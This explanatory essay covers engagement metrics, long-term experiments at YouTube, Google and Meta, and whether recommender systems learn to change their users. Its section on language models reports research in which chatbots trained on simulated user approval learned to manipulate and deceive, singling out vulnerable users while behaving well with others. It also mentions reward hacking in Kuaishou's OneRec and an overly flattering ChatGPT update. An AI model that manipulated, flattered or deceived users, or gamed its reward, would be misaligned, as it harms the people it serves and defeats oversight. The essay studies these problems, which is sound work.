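YouTube made a similar change in 2012. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* gives the account of Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of search and recommendations early in 2011. His team had been using machine learning to maximise clicks. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would then try more videos, and YouTube would count every click as a success.

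YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* announced that time watched would become more important than clicks. When the change took effect on 15 March, daily views fell by about 20 per cent, but the number of visitors held steady and watch time rose. The change would have failed an experiment judged by views. A few months later, YouTube described the result as "less clicking, more watching" and said that it now favoured suggestions that increased viewing of both the next video and the ones after it. In October it extended the approach to search, citing positive experimental results without giving figures.

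The change gave misleading thumbnails less of an advantage, which was probably good for viewers. It also suited the company, because longer viewing left more room for advertisements. The published evidence is not enough to separate the two motives. YouTube took more viewing as a sign that people were happier, but the evidence does not show how viewers felt about the extra time.

### How Google measured users learning to ignore advertisements

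People can also change their habits slowly in response to what a service shows them. On Google's search page, someone who keeps clicking on useless ads may gradually stop looking at ads. Google's researchers call this ads blindness and its opposite ads sightedness.

Suppose Google shows more advertisements and clicks per search immediately rise by 20 per cent. Over the next few months, users become 25 per cent less likely to click on any given advertisement. Clicks per search are then 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.90 of the original number, a loss of 10 per cent. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found that running an experiment for months was not enough to detect this slow change in users' behaviour, because seasons and other changes to the system also altered the immediate effect, often by more than the slow change itself.

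They solved this by adding a final period in which both groups saw the same advertisements again. Any remaining difference had to come from what users learned earlier. In the example, the treatment group would now click 25 per cent less than the control group on identical pages. The researchers also checked before the experiment that the two groups behaved alike.

This design gave Google an answer only at the end. To follow the change as it happened, the researchers added a second group that also saw the new advertisements. They picked its members afresh each day from a large pool of people who normally saw the old ones. Both groups saw the same pages on any given day, but only the first had been seeing them for weeks. Across ten changes to the system, users' willingness to click approached a new level along roughly exponential curves.

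The full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), reports that the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked on drove the learning. It measured quality by the relevance of the advertisement and of the page it led to. Google used these results to build a launch metric that predicts long-term effects from short-term data. It had already changed its auction in 2011 to give more weight to satisfaction after a click, and over two years it cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search page by about half. These are Google's own findings, from a small number of studies that each took about three months, but the company acted on them even though this immediately reduced its advertising space.

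### When the early result points the wrong way

In Google's case, a change that looked profitable at first could lose money later. Other companies have reported similar reversals, three of which Sigerson and colleagues collect:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only the most relevant notifications | Use falls | Use is higher after a year |
| Facebook removes quality terms, including its clickbait penalty, for some users | Activity rises, with about 0.4% more posts seen after a month | Activity is lower after two years |
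| YouTube lowers the ranking of tabloid-style videos | Watch time falls by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time is higher after three months |

*Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post, quotes the Facebook team's account of the notification experiment. The team suspected that people who were happier with their notifications would eventually use the app more, so they kept the test going for a year. Visits by the group that received fewer notifications gradually recovered and eventually exceeded those of the group with the usual notifications. The quoted passage does not give the size of the gain. A normal two-week test would have led Facebook to keep sending more notifications.

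Meta (2022) reports an approach to Instagram notifications that did not depend on waiting. The earlier model selected notifications that people were likely to click, but many went to people who would have opened the app anyway. The new model estimates how much difference each notification makes. With it, Meta sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a further cut in notifications that also raised the click rate. A higher click rate is weaker evidence of a benefit, because it can rise while total clicks fall. If 100 notifications get 5 clicks and a service drops the 50 that got only one of them, the click rate rises from 5 to 8 per cent while clicks fall from 5 to 4.

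### Surrogates for slow outcomes

Outcomes such as retention may take 30, 60 or 90 days to measure, as *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) notes, but companies have to make launch decisions sooner. They therefore use surrogates, short-term measures that stand in for the slow outcomes. The simplest is an early reading of the same quantity, such as visits in the first week in place of visits over six months. A surrogate index combines several early measures into a prediction of the slow outcome.

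Suppose records of past users give this rule:

chance of being active after 60 days = 0.30 + 0.05 × days active in the first week

If a new version raises the average number of active days from 4.0 to 4.2, the rule predicts that the share of users active after 60 days will rise from 50 to 51 per cent. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) states the two assumptions behind this prediction. The first, surrogacy, is that once we know how active users were in the first week, knowing which version they had does not help us predict whether they will be active on day 60. The second, comparability, is that the relationship in the old records also holds in the new experiment.

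Both assumptions can fail when a company starts to optimise the surrogate. The service could raise first-week activity by sending a notification every day. Some people would open the app in response, get annoyed and delete it in the second week. Retention would fall even though the rule predicted a gain. Workshop participants called this problem metric gaming. A company that tests thousands of changes against one surrogate is likely to find ways of raising it that were rare when analysts fitted the rule.

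The rule may also be wrong from the start. People with a lot of free time tend to be active both in the first week and on day 60, so the figure of 0.05 partly reflects how much free time people have. Persuading a busy person to visit on one more day may have a much smaller effect. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, methods based on such records often gave biased estimates of the long-term effects of advertising, and sometimes got the direction wrong.

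Cunningham (2023) prefers to check across past experiments whether changes that raised the early measure also raised the later one. The workshop participants agreed, but few companies have run enough long experiments to do this well. The comparison can also mislead, because if one group happens to contain more active people, it will score higher on both measures, and the two will seem linked even when no change had any effect.

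It is less clear how often surrogates mislead. Most of the experts at the workshop thought that full reversals were rare and that published accounts exaggerate them because they are interesting. Netflix found that in 200 tests, the decision at two weeks would have matched the one at two months 95 per cent of the time. At Microsoft, Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

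These figures are reassuring about ordinary changes, but they cover fairly short periods. The reversal in Facebook's clickbait experiment appeared between one month and two years in, so a comparison of two weeks with two months could easily have missed it. Companies also tend to stop clearly bad experiments early, so the long ones are not a fair sample. The experts named changes to content quality among those most likely to produce reversals. Disputes about engagement are often about those changes, so a general agreement rate of 95 per cent does not settle them.

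### What short experiments miss

Even when an effect does not reverse, a short test can badly underestimate it. Workshop participants said that the effect of a ranking change on a social media platform's daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If that effect follows an exponential curve like those at Google, a one-week test captures about 15 per cent of it and a two-week test about 28 per cent.

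Experiments also assume that one user's version does not affect anyone else. Suppose X tests its boost for friends' posts on half its users. Those users write more replies, some of which go to friends in the control group, who then visit more often. If visits rise by 3 per cent in the treatment group and by 1 per cent in the control group, the test shows a gain of about 2 per cent, although a full launch would probably bring at least 3. The test would also understate the harm from a change that starts quarrels if those quarrels spread to the control group.

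Creators and advertisers may react only after a full launch. A test on 1 per cent of viewers hardly changes a video maker's income, so the maker has little reason to make different videos. After YouTube switched to watch time, it heard from some creators who had shortened their videos and others who had lengthened them, all hoping to suit the new system. Goodrow recalled one whose misleading videos no longer made money and who said he would have to go back to work. Hohnhold and colleagues warn that experiments which assign users to versions are not suited to measuring such effects on advertisers and publishers.

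A short test also includes too few of the people who rarely visit. A one-week experiment includes everyone who comes daily, but only about 23 per cent of those who come on one random day a month. Karfunkel describes a method developed at Pinterest to estimate how many people a change would reach over a whole quarter. People who have stopped visiting do not appear in the test at all, so a service that has driven them away cannot learn from its remaining users what would bring them back.

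### Company goals disclosed in court

Launch metrics usually stay private, but lawsuits against Meta have made some of its broader goals public. Eastern Eye's *Zuckerberg denies targeting teens* reports on emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set targets for increasing time spent by double-digit percentages. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, once made the total time teenagers spent on the app a company goal, according to Block and Sulkin's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Courtroom Reckoning* (2026).

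In a deposition reported in WSOC-TV's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg says in deposition that he resisted censoring platforms*, Zuckerberg acknowledged that time spent had been one of Meta's major engagement goals, and said the company had focused on other metrics since sometime in 2017.

Some later documents are harder to interpret. *Takeaways* (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026) describes a 2022 list of "milestones" for Instagram, shown to a jury in Los Angeles, in which average use rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg testified that these were not goals but what the company expected to see if it did good work. In another document, Mosseri wrote that his "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Zuckerberg called time spent a way of measuring progress against competitors.

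A forecast affects which changes a company launches only if managers judge their teams by it. If they do, a team falling short has a reason to favour changes that raise the number, whether the document calls it a goal or a milestone. The reports do not say whether Meta used the milestones this way, or which metric decided any particular test. Lawyers for the people suing Meta also chose which documents to show.

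At a trial in Oakland in August 2026, four states argued that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook children and had lied about the risks (Ruwitch, 2026, *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta in child safety*). The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026) quotes an internal document that described teenagers as "hooked". This is evidence of what somebody at Meta believed about the product, but it does not identify a launch metric. According to a headline carried with ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026), Meta has settled with states.

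### Does retention align the service with its users?

In Los Angeles, Zuckerberg also called it a misconception that more time on the apps is always better for Meta's business, since people having a bad experience have little reason to stay (WSKG, *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, 2026). On this view, a company that selects for retention will end up giving users what they want, even if its only aim is profit.

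Several of the experiments support him. Bing's users came back less often when its results got worse, Google's users stopped clicking on poor ads, and Facebook gained visits by interrupting people less. Pinterest's chief executive makes a similar claim in Fortune (2025), crediting the decision to make under-16s' accounts private with helping the company win over young users, although investors had feared the opposite. But he had no control group, and Pinterest changed in other ways too.

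In the experiments, users disliked something and responded by leaving or ignoring it. The argument is weaker for a habit that people regret but continue. Suppose 100 people open a video app every night of a 30-day month. Eighty are glad they did, and the other twenty keep meaning to go to bed earlier. The service tests a bedtime reminder, which has no effect on the eighty but helps the twenty cut down to 10 nights, as they wanted. Average use falls from 30 nights to 26. Judged by retention, the reminder has failed, so the company drops it.

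Real people do form habits of this kind. Newport's *Top Economists Study What Happens When You Stop Using Facebook* summarises an experiment in which some users deactivated their accounts. This freed an average of an hour a day, and they reported small but significant improvements in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. Afterwards they planned to use Facebook much less. Before the experiment, a retention metric would have counted their daily visits as a success. The results are averages of self-reports, so they do not show how many users regretted the habit.

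High retention does not prove that users are satisfied, because it can also reflect how easily a group forms habits. According to a 2020 Meta document shown in court, 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Meta's apps, even though the company's rules did not allow them to have accounts.

Writing for YouTube in 2021, Goodrow described the problem from his own experience. He recalled staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. Those nights increased watch time, and if he opened YouTube again the next day, they increased retention too.

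## Do recommendation systems learn to change their users?

A viewing habit raises a service's measured retention whether the user arrived with the habit or developed it there. Some critics conclude that recommendation systems learn to create such habits, because users who develop them click more. Whether a system can learn this depends on what its training rewards. For a model that only predicts clicks, a short calculation gives most of the answer.

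### Learning and steering

In performative prediction, a prediction influences the outcome it is about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give two examples in *Performative Prediction*. If a model predicts that a visitor will like a video and the site therefore displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. A model can therefore become accurate either by fitting people's present behaviour, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by making predictions that push behaviour towards something easier to predict, which they call steering.

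Suppose a video service predicts a probability θ that a user will click on a football video. A higher prediction gives the video a better place on the page, so the true click probability becomes

p = 0.2 + 0.5θ

If the service predicts 0, the user clicks 20 per cent of the time, and if it predicts 1, the user clicks 70 per cent of the time. To keep the arithmetic short, let the loss be the squared error (y − θ)² instead of the log loss. A click then costs (1 − θ)² and a non-click costs θ², so the average loss after the service deploys the prediction is

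p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)θ² = 0.2 + 0.1θ

Ordinary retraining fits each new model to the clicks recorded under the previous one. If the service starts with θ = 0.9, the user clicks 65 per cent of the time, so the next model predicts 0.65. The click rate then falls to 0.525, and the next model predicts that. Each round halves the distance to 0.4, where the prediction equals the click rate and retraining no longer changes the model. The loss there is 0.24.

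With θ = 0 the loss falls to 0.20, even though the prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points. The user now clicks one time in five instead of two times in five, and someone who rarely clicks is easier to predict. This lowers the loss by more than the wrong prediction raises it.

### The gradient after deployment

The same example shows why stochastic gradient descent stops at 0.4. Write p_θ(z) for the probability of an outcome z once the model with parameters θ is live. The average loss after deployment is the sum, over all outcomes, of p_θ(z) × loss(z; θ). The parameters appear in both factors, so the product rule gives two terms. Since the slope of p_θ equals p_θ times the slope of its logarithm, the result is

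gradient = E[∇loss] + E[loss × ∇log p_θ]

where E is the average over outcomes under the live model. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, derive this formula. E[∇loss] is the learning term, which treats the data as fixed. E[loss × ∇log p_θ] is the steering term, which measures how the loss changes because people behave differently.

In the football example, the learning term is θ − 0.4 and the steering term is 0.5 − θ. At θ = 0.4 the learning term is zero, but the steering term is 0.1, so a lower prediction would still reduce the loss by changing the user. An ordinary training step computes only ∇loss for an example from the log, so it follows the learning term and leaves out the steering term.

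Testing new models on old logs doesn't reward them for changing the user's behaviour. While the service is running with θ = 0.4, the user clicks 40 per cent of the time. On that log, a model that predicts 0 has a loss of 0.40, against 0.24 for the current one, so an engineer would reject it. Its advantage appears only after the service deploys it and the click rate falls.

Steering can also increase clicks. If the click probability were 0.4 + 0.5θ, retraining would settle at θ = 0.8 with a loss of 0.16, but the lowest loss would be 0.10 at θ = 1, where the user clicks nine times in ten. A learner that included the steering term would steer the user towards whichever predictable pattern it could reach, whether frequent clicking or hardly any. With log loss, the best prediction in the original example would be about 0.18 instead of 0, because log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

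### When retraining settles down

The model with θ = 0.4 is what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call performatively stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data it produces. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, had already shown in 1954 that a published forecast can come true even when it affects the outcome. If the outcome is a number between 0 and 1 and varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast must equal the outcome it leads to.

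A 2020 theorem by Perdomo and colleagues, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, guarantees that retraining finds such a point if the loss is suitably curved and people do not respond too strongly to changes in the model. For squared error in this example, a change of 0.1 in the prediction has to move the click rate by less than 0.1. The click rate moves by 0.05, so the distance halves each time. Without such conditions, retraining can fail. In one small example by Izzo and colleagues, retraining by gradient steps settles at twice the best value, while fitting a new model from scratch each round can make the model jump between the two ends of its range forever.

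*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) notes that stable models can be drastically worse than the best ones, meaning that their loss after deployment is higher, not that they are worse for the user. In the football example, the stable model is perfectly calibrated, while the "optimal" one is badly wrong about a user it has made more predictable.

To follow the steering term, engineers would have to estimate how people respond to the model's parameters. Izzo and colleagues do this by comparing data from successive deployments. They have to assume the general form of the data's distribution, and the basic version of their method needs at least as many earlier deployments as the model has parameters. YouTube's retrieval model has billions of parameters. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) calls it "fairly unrealistic" to expect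 an exact formula for p_θ in practice. Its estimator needs only a model of how deployment shifts the data, but engineers would still have to build that model deliberately.

A simpler way to pick up the effect is to deploy several versions and compare the results. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe optimisation methods that do this without calculating a slope for the response, and a launch experiment works the same way. If a company kept whichever click model had the lowest loss on its own users, it would keep the one with θ = 0. Companies usually judge experiments by engagement or retention instead, so they would select versions whose users click more or return more often.

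### Rewards for what the user does later

Reinforcement learning can include users' later behaviour directly in the training objective. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a candidate generator that YouTube trained this way. The model, called a policy, uses a summary of what the user has watched to give each of millions of videos a probability of being recommended next. Each recommendation receives a reward based on signals such as clicks and watch time, and training aims to maximise the total reward over the whole sequence of recommendations.

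The algorithm, called REINFORCE, changes the parameters in the direction

Rₜ × ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ), where Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. A video that preceded a lot of reward becomes more likely to be recommended to similar users. This looks much like the steering term, with reward in place of loss, but the probabilities in this formula are the policy's, which the engineers can compute. They don't need a formula for how users respond, because the log contains examples of what users did next.

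Suppose a highlights clip earns a reward of 1.0 and the two recommendations after it earn 0.2 each, while the first episode of a baking series and the two recommendations after it earn 0.6 each. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the clip is better. With γ = 0.9, the clip's total is 1.0 + 0.18 + 0.162 ≈ 1.34 and the series' total is 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 ≈ 1.63, so training favours the series.

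The later rewards could be higher because the user had always wanted a baking series, or because the first episode got the user interested in baking. The total reward is the same either way, so training that counts later rewards will reinforce both kinds of recommendation unless engineers distinguish between them.

YouTube could not update the policy immediately after each recommendation. It collected feedback every several hours, and much of it was on videos chosen by other recommenders. Chen and colleagues therefore used a form of inverse-propensity weighting. They multiplied each example's reward by π/β, where π is the new policy's probability of choosing the video and β is the estimated probability that the earlier systems would have chosen it. If the earlier systems chose a video 1 per cent of the time and the new policy would choose it 3 per cent of the time, its reward counts three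 times.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts a simulation that shows why the weighting is necessary. Ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old system shows the least rewarding ones most often. Without the weighting, a learner ends up choosing items in proportion to reward times past exposure, so it favours the items worth 5 and 6 and chooses the best item only about 4.5 per cent of the time. With the weighting, the learner finds the best item.

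An exact correction for a whole sequence would also account for the later recommendations and for how often the new policy would bring users into each state. Chen and colleagues left these factors out because they made the estimates too noisy. The resulting update credits a video with the rewards that followed it under the old recommenders, which only roughly match those that would follow under the new one. This makes it poorly suited to finding elaborate ways to change someone, though simple ones could still show up in the logged rewards.

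### OneRec and the length of the horizon

Some systems trained with reinforcement learning do not optimise for the long term. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a generative recommender, which generates a video's code as YouTube's newer retrieval model does. It first trains on about 18 billion examples a day to predict the codes of videos in the log. Then it generates codes for 512 videos for each of a random 1 per cent of users in the training data, and a separate reward model scores each video.

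The update depends on how a video's score compares with the scores of the other videos generated for the same user. If three videos score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Training then makes the highest-scoring video more likely to be generated and the lowest-scoring one less likely. The score, called the P-Score, comes from a network trained on labels such as clicks, likes and long views. It predicts how this user will respond to this video, so this part of the training includes no reward for changing the user.

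Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, also argue that OneRec aligns its recommendations with the reward model and does not optimise long-term reward. Their own music recommendation system, developed at the Russian company VK, is designed to take later rewards into account. Each track earns 1 point for a like plus a tenth of the share of the track that the user heard. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward ten tracks later counts for about 35 per cent of its value and one thirty tracks later for about 4 per cent. The sequence ends when the user looks for something independently, for example by searching for a particular song.

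Matveev and colleagues also tried simulating the user at the moment of recommendation. A model of user feedback predicts how someone would respond to a candidate track and to the tracks after it, and the system picks the candidate with the highest total predicted reward. Of the designs described here, this comes closest to planning around a person's reactions. They tested it only on stored data. More computing power produced higher predicted rewards, but the feedback model used to choose the tracks also made those predictions, so real listeners might not have responded as well.

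| System | Reward | How far ahead it counts | How it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's REINFORCE recommender | Signals such as clicks and watch time | Later recommendations, discounted | Simulations and live experiments |
| YouTube's ranking network of 2024 | Measure of satisfaction | Pages following a click, discounted | Live experiments |
| Kuaishou's OneRec | P-Score, from predicted actions | One video | Live experiments |
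| VK's music retriever | Likes and share of track heard | One session, discounted | Stored data only |

OneRec's experiments also show that a reward can change users' behaviour without necessarily changing their tastes. In one test, the engineers rewarded only the predicted chance that a user would view the video. With 32 generated candidates per request, this reward increased the gain in watch time over Kuaishou's existing system from 1.62 to 3.17 per cent, but the drop in the number of videos viewed grew from 4.18 to 9.87 per cent. People were watching fewer videos for longer, perhaps only because the system was choosing different videos. With the P-Score as the reward, watch time and the number of videos viewed both rose slightly.

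In another comparison, letting the current recommendation model generate its own training examples raised the predicted view rate by 5.6 per cent, but the gain in time spent on the app rose only from 1.51 to 1.56 per cent. The engineers attributed this to "slight reward hacking", in which training exploits flaws in the definition of the reward. The recommendation model had become better at getting high scores from the reward model, without a matching effect on users. Without filtering, OneRec also showed more videos from content farms, which mostly repackage other people's clips. Kuaishou reduced the reward for such videos once their share passed a limit, and their exposure fell by 9.59 per cent while watch time remained stable.

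### Russell's argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known case against these systems in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks does best by changing people's preferences to make their behaviour more predictable, because it can then show them items they are likely to click on. He suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on.

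For this to happen in a real service, recommendations must be able to change users' preferences appreciably. Those changes must improve the system's results on its objective within its time horizon, and training or selection must respond to that improvement. The data must also be sufficient to identify which changes produce it. The changes are grounds for objecting to the system only if they are bad for the user. Each of these conditions can fail independently, so a system may meet some of them and still not do what Russell describes.

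As the football example suggests, a user who is easy to predict isn't necessarily valuable to a service, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable. In the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, people at the political extremes said they would like or share about half of what they read, more than moderates did. A yes-or-no outcome is hardest to predict when its chance is one half, so by this measure they were slightly less predictable than moderates, though more engaged. Russell was talking about which items people choose, and these figures don't measure how predictable those choices are. But they do show that selecting for accurate predictions and selecting for engagement could push in different directions.

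### Will a changed user pay off soon enough?

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) illustrates how a recommender that optimises long-term reward can learn to change its users. Evans and Kasirzadeh simulated a recommender of political media and trained it by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward from each action. The simulated users became more polarised when they saw polarising content, and then clicked more reliably on content that matched their new position. The recommender consistently learned to polarise users early on and then recommend content that matched their new positions.

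The researchers programmed the simulated users to behave this way, so the result is not evidence of how easily real people polarise. It does show that an ordinary learning algorithm can learn to exploit such a tendency without being instructed to manipulate anyone, if the tendency exists and the reward covers a long enough period.

Production systems have much shorter horizons. OneRec's reward covers one video, and VK's discounting gives almost no weight to anything beyond a few dozen tracks. People's tastes presumably take longer than that to change, as ads blindness did, so these rewards would probably miss the effect. But a change of mood or attention could still raise the reward within an hour. Someone who has just watched three alarming videos may be more likely to open a fourth, and a session-level reward would count that view.

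Launch decisions also extend the period over which a system is optimised. Kuaishou tested OneRec in a one-week experiment that measured time spent on the app and a seven-day measure called LT7. In the main app, the version that used the reward model to choose among the generated recommendations raised time spent by 0.54 per cent and LT7 by 0.05 per cent. A system whose reward covers only one video can therefore still be selected for its effects over a week, or over a year if the company runs an experiment as long as Facebook's test of notifications.

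### Does training or selection register the effect?

The calculation above shows that gradient descent leaves out the steering term when it trains a click predictor on logs. Steering that arises from selection between trained models is harder to rule out. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this selection in toy environments, again without real users.

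One test by Krueger and colleagues resembles a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its future self. One action brings more reward now but makes the next step worse. A learner trained only for immediate reward should take it every time. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. Some of these learners failed the test by giving up immediate reward to improve later steps, although their own training objective still counted only immediate reward. This happened because the outer loop favoured learners that happened to make their own later steps more rewarding. Q-learning sometimes failed the test as well.

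Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated content service, where recommendations could change users' interests and drive some users away. The inner model was trained only to predict clicks. With strong population-based training, its predictions became more accurate partly because the simulated user population changed.

A launch process has a similar structure but is far slower and noisier. A company may test a thousand changes, none of which alters users in a way that shows up in the metric. The simulations show that selection can reward such changes even when training cannot, but not how often this happens in practice.

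The researchers solved this by moving learners between environments. A learner that improved its environment then passed the benefit to another learner and gained nothing itself. With this change, the learners passed the test. A web service could do something similar by giving each user a different version every day. Changes that build up over weeks would then be spread across all the versions, so no single version would be rewarded for them. But this would also prevent the company from detecting slow harm, since Google's method of measuring ads blindness depends on keeping some users on the same version for weeks.

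### Can recommendations change what people prefer?

Google's experiments on ads blindness are good evidence that what a service shows can alter later behaviour. But users had learned whether advertisements were worth looking at, which is closer to a belief about the page than to a taste in products. Similarly, a user who clicks on more football after a month of football videos may enjoy the sport more, have learned to follow the league, or have got into the habit of clicking. Click data alone don't show which of these changes occurred. Russell's argument also depends on the changes being large enough to matter to the ranking.

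Users may also resist. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who know that content influences them and choose how much of it to consume. In the model, users who consume less as their opinions drift can prevent or limit the shift and still benefit from the platform. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds an idea from psychology called hedonic adaptation, under which people return to a baseline opinion after a temporary change. If that is right, a user who cuts back will return to their baseline, and a recommender would need continued effort to maintain the new opinion.

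Both papers reach their conclusions through mathematics and numerical experiments. The conclusions depend on users noticing the drift and disliking it, which is doubtful when the change is gradual. The music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues showed that some people do react, but they may be steering the algorithm towards what they currently enjoy, which would not protect them from coming to enjoy something else.

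### Can the data show which changes pay?

An algorithm can't easily learn from a log that a recommendation changed someone and that the change improved the outcome it optimises. People who watched many conspiracy videos and later became heavy users may have been heading toward heavy use already. Correcting for the fact that an older recommender produced the log also becomes much less reliable over long sequences, because the weights multiply. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten recommendations, the sequence gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If it is half as likely each time, the weight is about 0.001. A few unusual sequences can then dominate the estimate. Matveev and colleagues therefore limit the number of factors they multiply, which makes learning more stable but introduces some bias.

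Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, show that interaction logs can, in a favourable case, contain enough information to predict how a recommender will change its users' preferences. They trained a model on the interaction histories of simulated users and used it to predict how those users' preferences would develop under recommenders that had never been deployed. The predictions were accurate enough to help compare recommenders before launch and to train a new one. When trained to maximise long-term engagement, the new recommender shifted the simulated users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Real people are less regular than simulated ones, and outside events also change their interests.

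Experiments on language models suggest the same. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train chatbots on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to get approval through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Further safety training and filtering by another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. That case involved real users, but flattery can win their approval without changing their preferences.

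Launch experiments avoid much of the statistical difficulty because they assign users at random. A company can select for a change in users only if one of the versions it tests happens to produce it. Launch experiments are therefore less able than reinforcement learning to find new ways of changing users, but they also depend less on a good model of people.

### Are the changes bad for the user?

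Suppose a music service plays someone a little jazz, and they grow to love it and listen for an extra hour a week. If the service's algorithm is rewarded for long-term listening, it would be reinforced for causing this change. Most people would call this a good recommendation. Teachers and friends also change our tastes, so anyone who objects to recommendation systems changing their users needs a way to tell which changes to avoid.

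Carroll and colleagues propose comparing how users change with how they would have changed without interference from the system. They treat small deviations from that path as safe and penalise larger ones in the training objective. In their simulations, recommenders trained with this penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar proposal more explicit. It compares a person's expected preferences under a candidate policy with those under a baseline policy, adds up the differences over time, and limits both the total and the difference at any single step. For example, a user's interest in short videos might rise from 0.50 to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 over three weeks under the baseline, and to 0.53, 0.58 and 0.62 under the candidate. The differences of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.09 add up to 0.17, so a limit of 0.15 on the total would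 rule out the candidate. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, the proposal allows researchers to compare what people choose in the same fixed situation instead, much as Google compared clicks on identical pages.

The weak point in both schemes is the baseline, because no feed leaves people unchanged. A reverse-chronological feed gives more influence to whoever posts most often, and people with no feed are still influenced by television and their neighbours. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that the right baseline depends on culture and a person's stage of development. A distance measure also does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. The jazz lover would use up the same budget as someone who had lost the patience for long films, so the limit protects people from rapid change whether or not they would welcome it.

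### Side effects and rewarded changes

A system can change its users even if nothing in its training or selection rewards the change. In the football example, retraining settles at a point where the user clicks 40 per cent of the time. If the service had predicted 0 and placed the video poorly, the user would have clicked 20 per cent of the time. The prediction has doubled the click rate as a side effect, even though the steering term would have pushed the other way. In popularity loops, too, a video can gain a lasting lead merely because an earlier model put it first.

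A recommender may change users' tastes as a side effect or because the change increases its reward. Researchers could test for this by comparing two recommenders with the same immediate reward, one that ignores future rewards (γ = 0) and one that counts them (γ = 0.9). If users' choices from an identical menu changed more under the second, the reward for later behaviour would probably be responsible. Kuaishou's tests of OneRec measured watch time, visits and actions such as likes. These can increase because users' tastes have changed or because the system predicts their existing tastes better, so the tests can't show which happened. X's feed has had lasting effects on whom people follow, but this doesn't show that anything in X's system rewarded those effects.

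Shortening the algorithm's planning horizon, or moving users between versions of it, removes a reward for changing people but doesn't prevent changes that are side effects. Someone whose feed fills with football because of an early wrong guess will see just as much football even if the discount factor is zero, meaning the algorithm counts only immediate rewards. A service can detect that kind of change only by following people over time and comparing them with others who saw something different, whether or not its algorithm was rewarded for changing them.

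## Engagement and what users want

Tracking people over time can show that a feed changed them, but someone still has to judge whether the change was good for them. Click counts can't settle that, because people sometimes click on things they would rather not see. How well engagement measures what users want also depends on what "want" means.

### Kinds of preference

People's revealed preferences are inferred from what they do, and their stated preferences from what they say. People also have ideal preferences, which are the ones they would like to have. For example, someone may want celebrity gossip but wish they wanted the news. Welfare is how well off a person is, and it is separate from all three kinds of preference. Someone can choose a film, say they want to see it, be glad that they want to see it, and still be miserable watching it.

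Suppose a user reads a post claiming that supermarket bread is poisonous and writes a furious reply. The log records the reply, which counts as much as ten likes in X's ranking formula, so the user's revealed preference seems to be for more such posts. If asked, the user might say they want fewer. They might also think correcting false claims is worth the irritation. We can't tell from the reply alone whether they were better off for having seen the post.

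Suppose a user saves a documentary on Sunday but watches an action film instead on Thursday evening. Saving and watching are both behaviour, so this is a conflict between two revealed preferences. The documentary may be the user's ideal preference, but the action film may have been the better choice after a long day.

A third user searches for the oven temperature for sourdough, reads it at the top of the page and leaves after four seconds. This user has no conflicting desires and got what they wanted, but the log of the visit is ambiguous, because someone who found nothing useful might also have left after four seconds.

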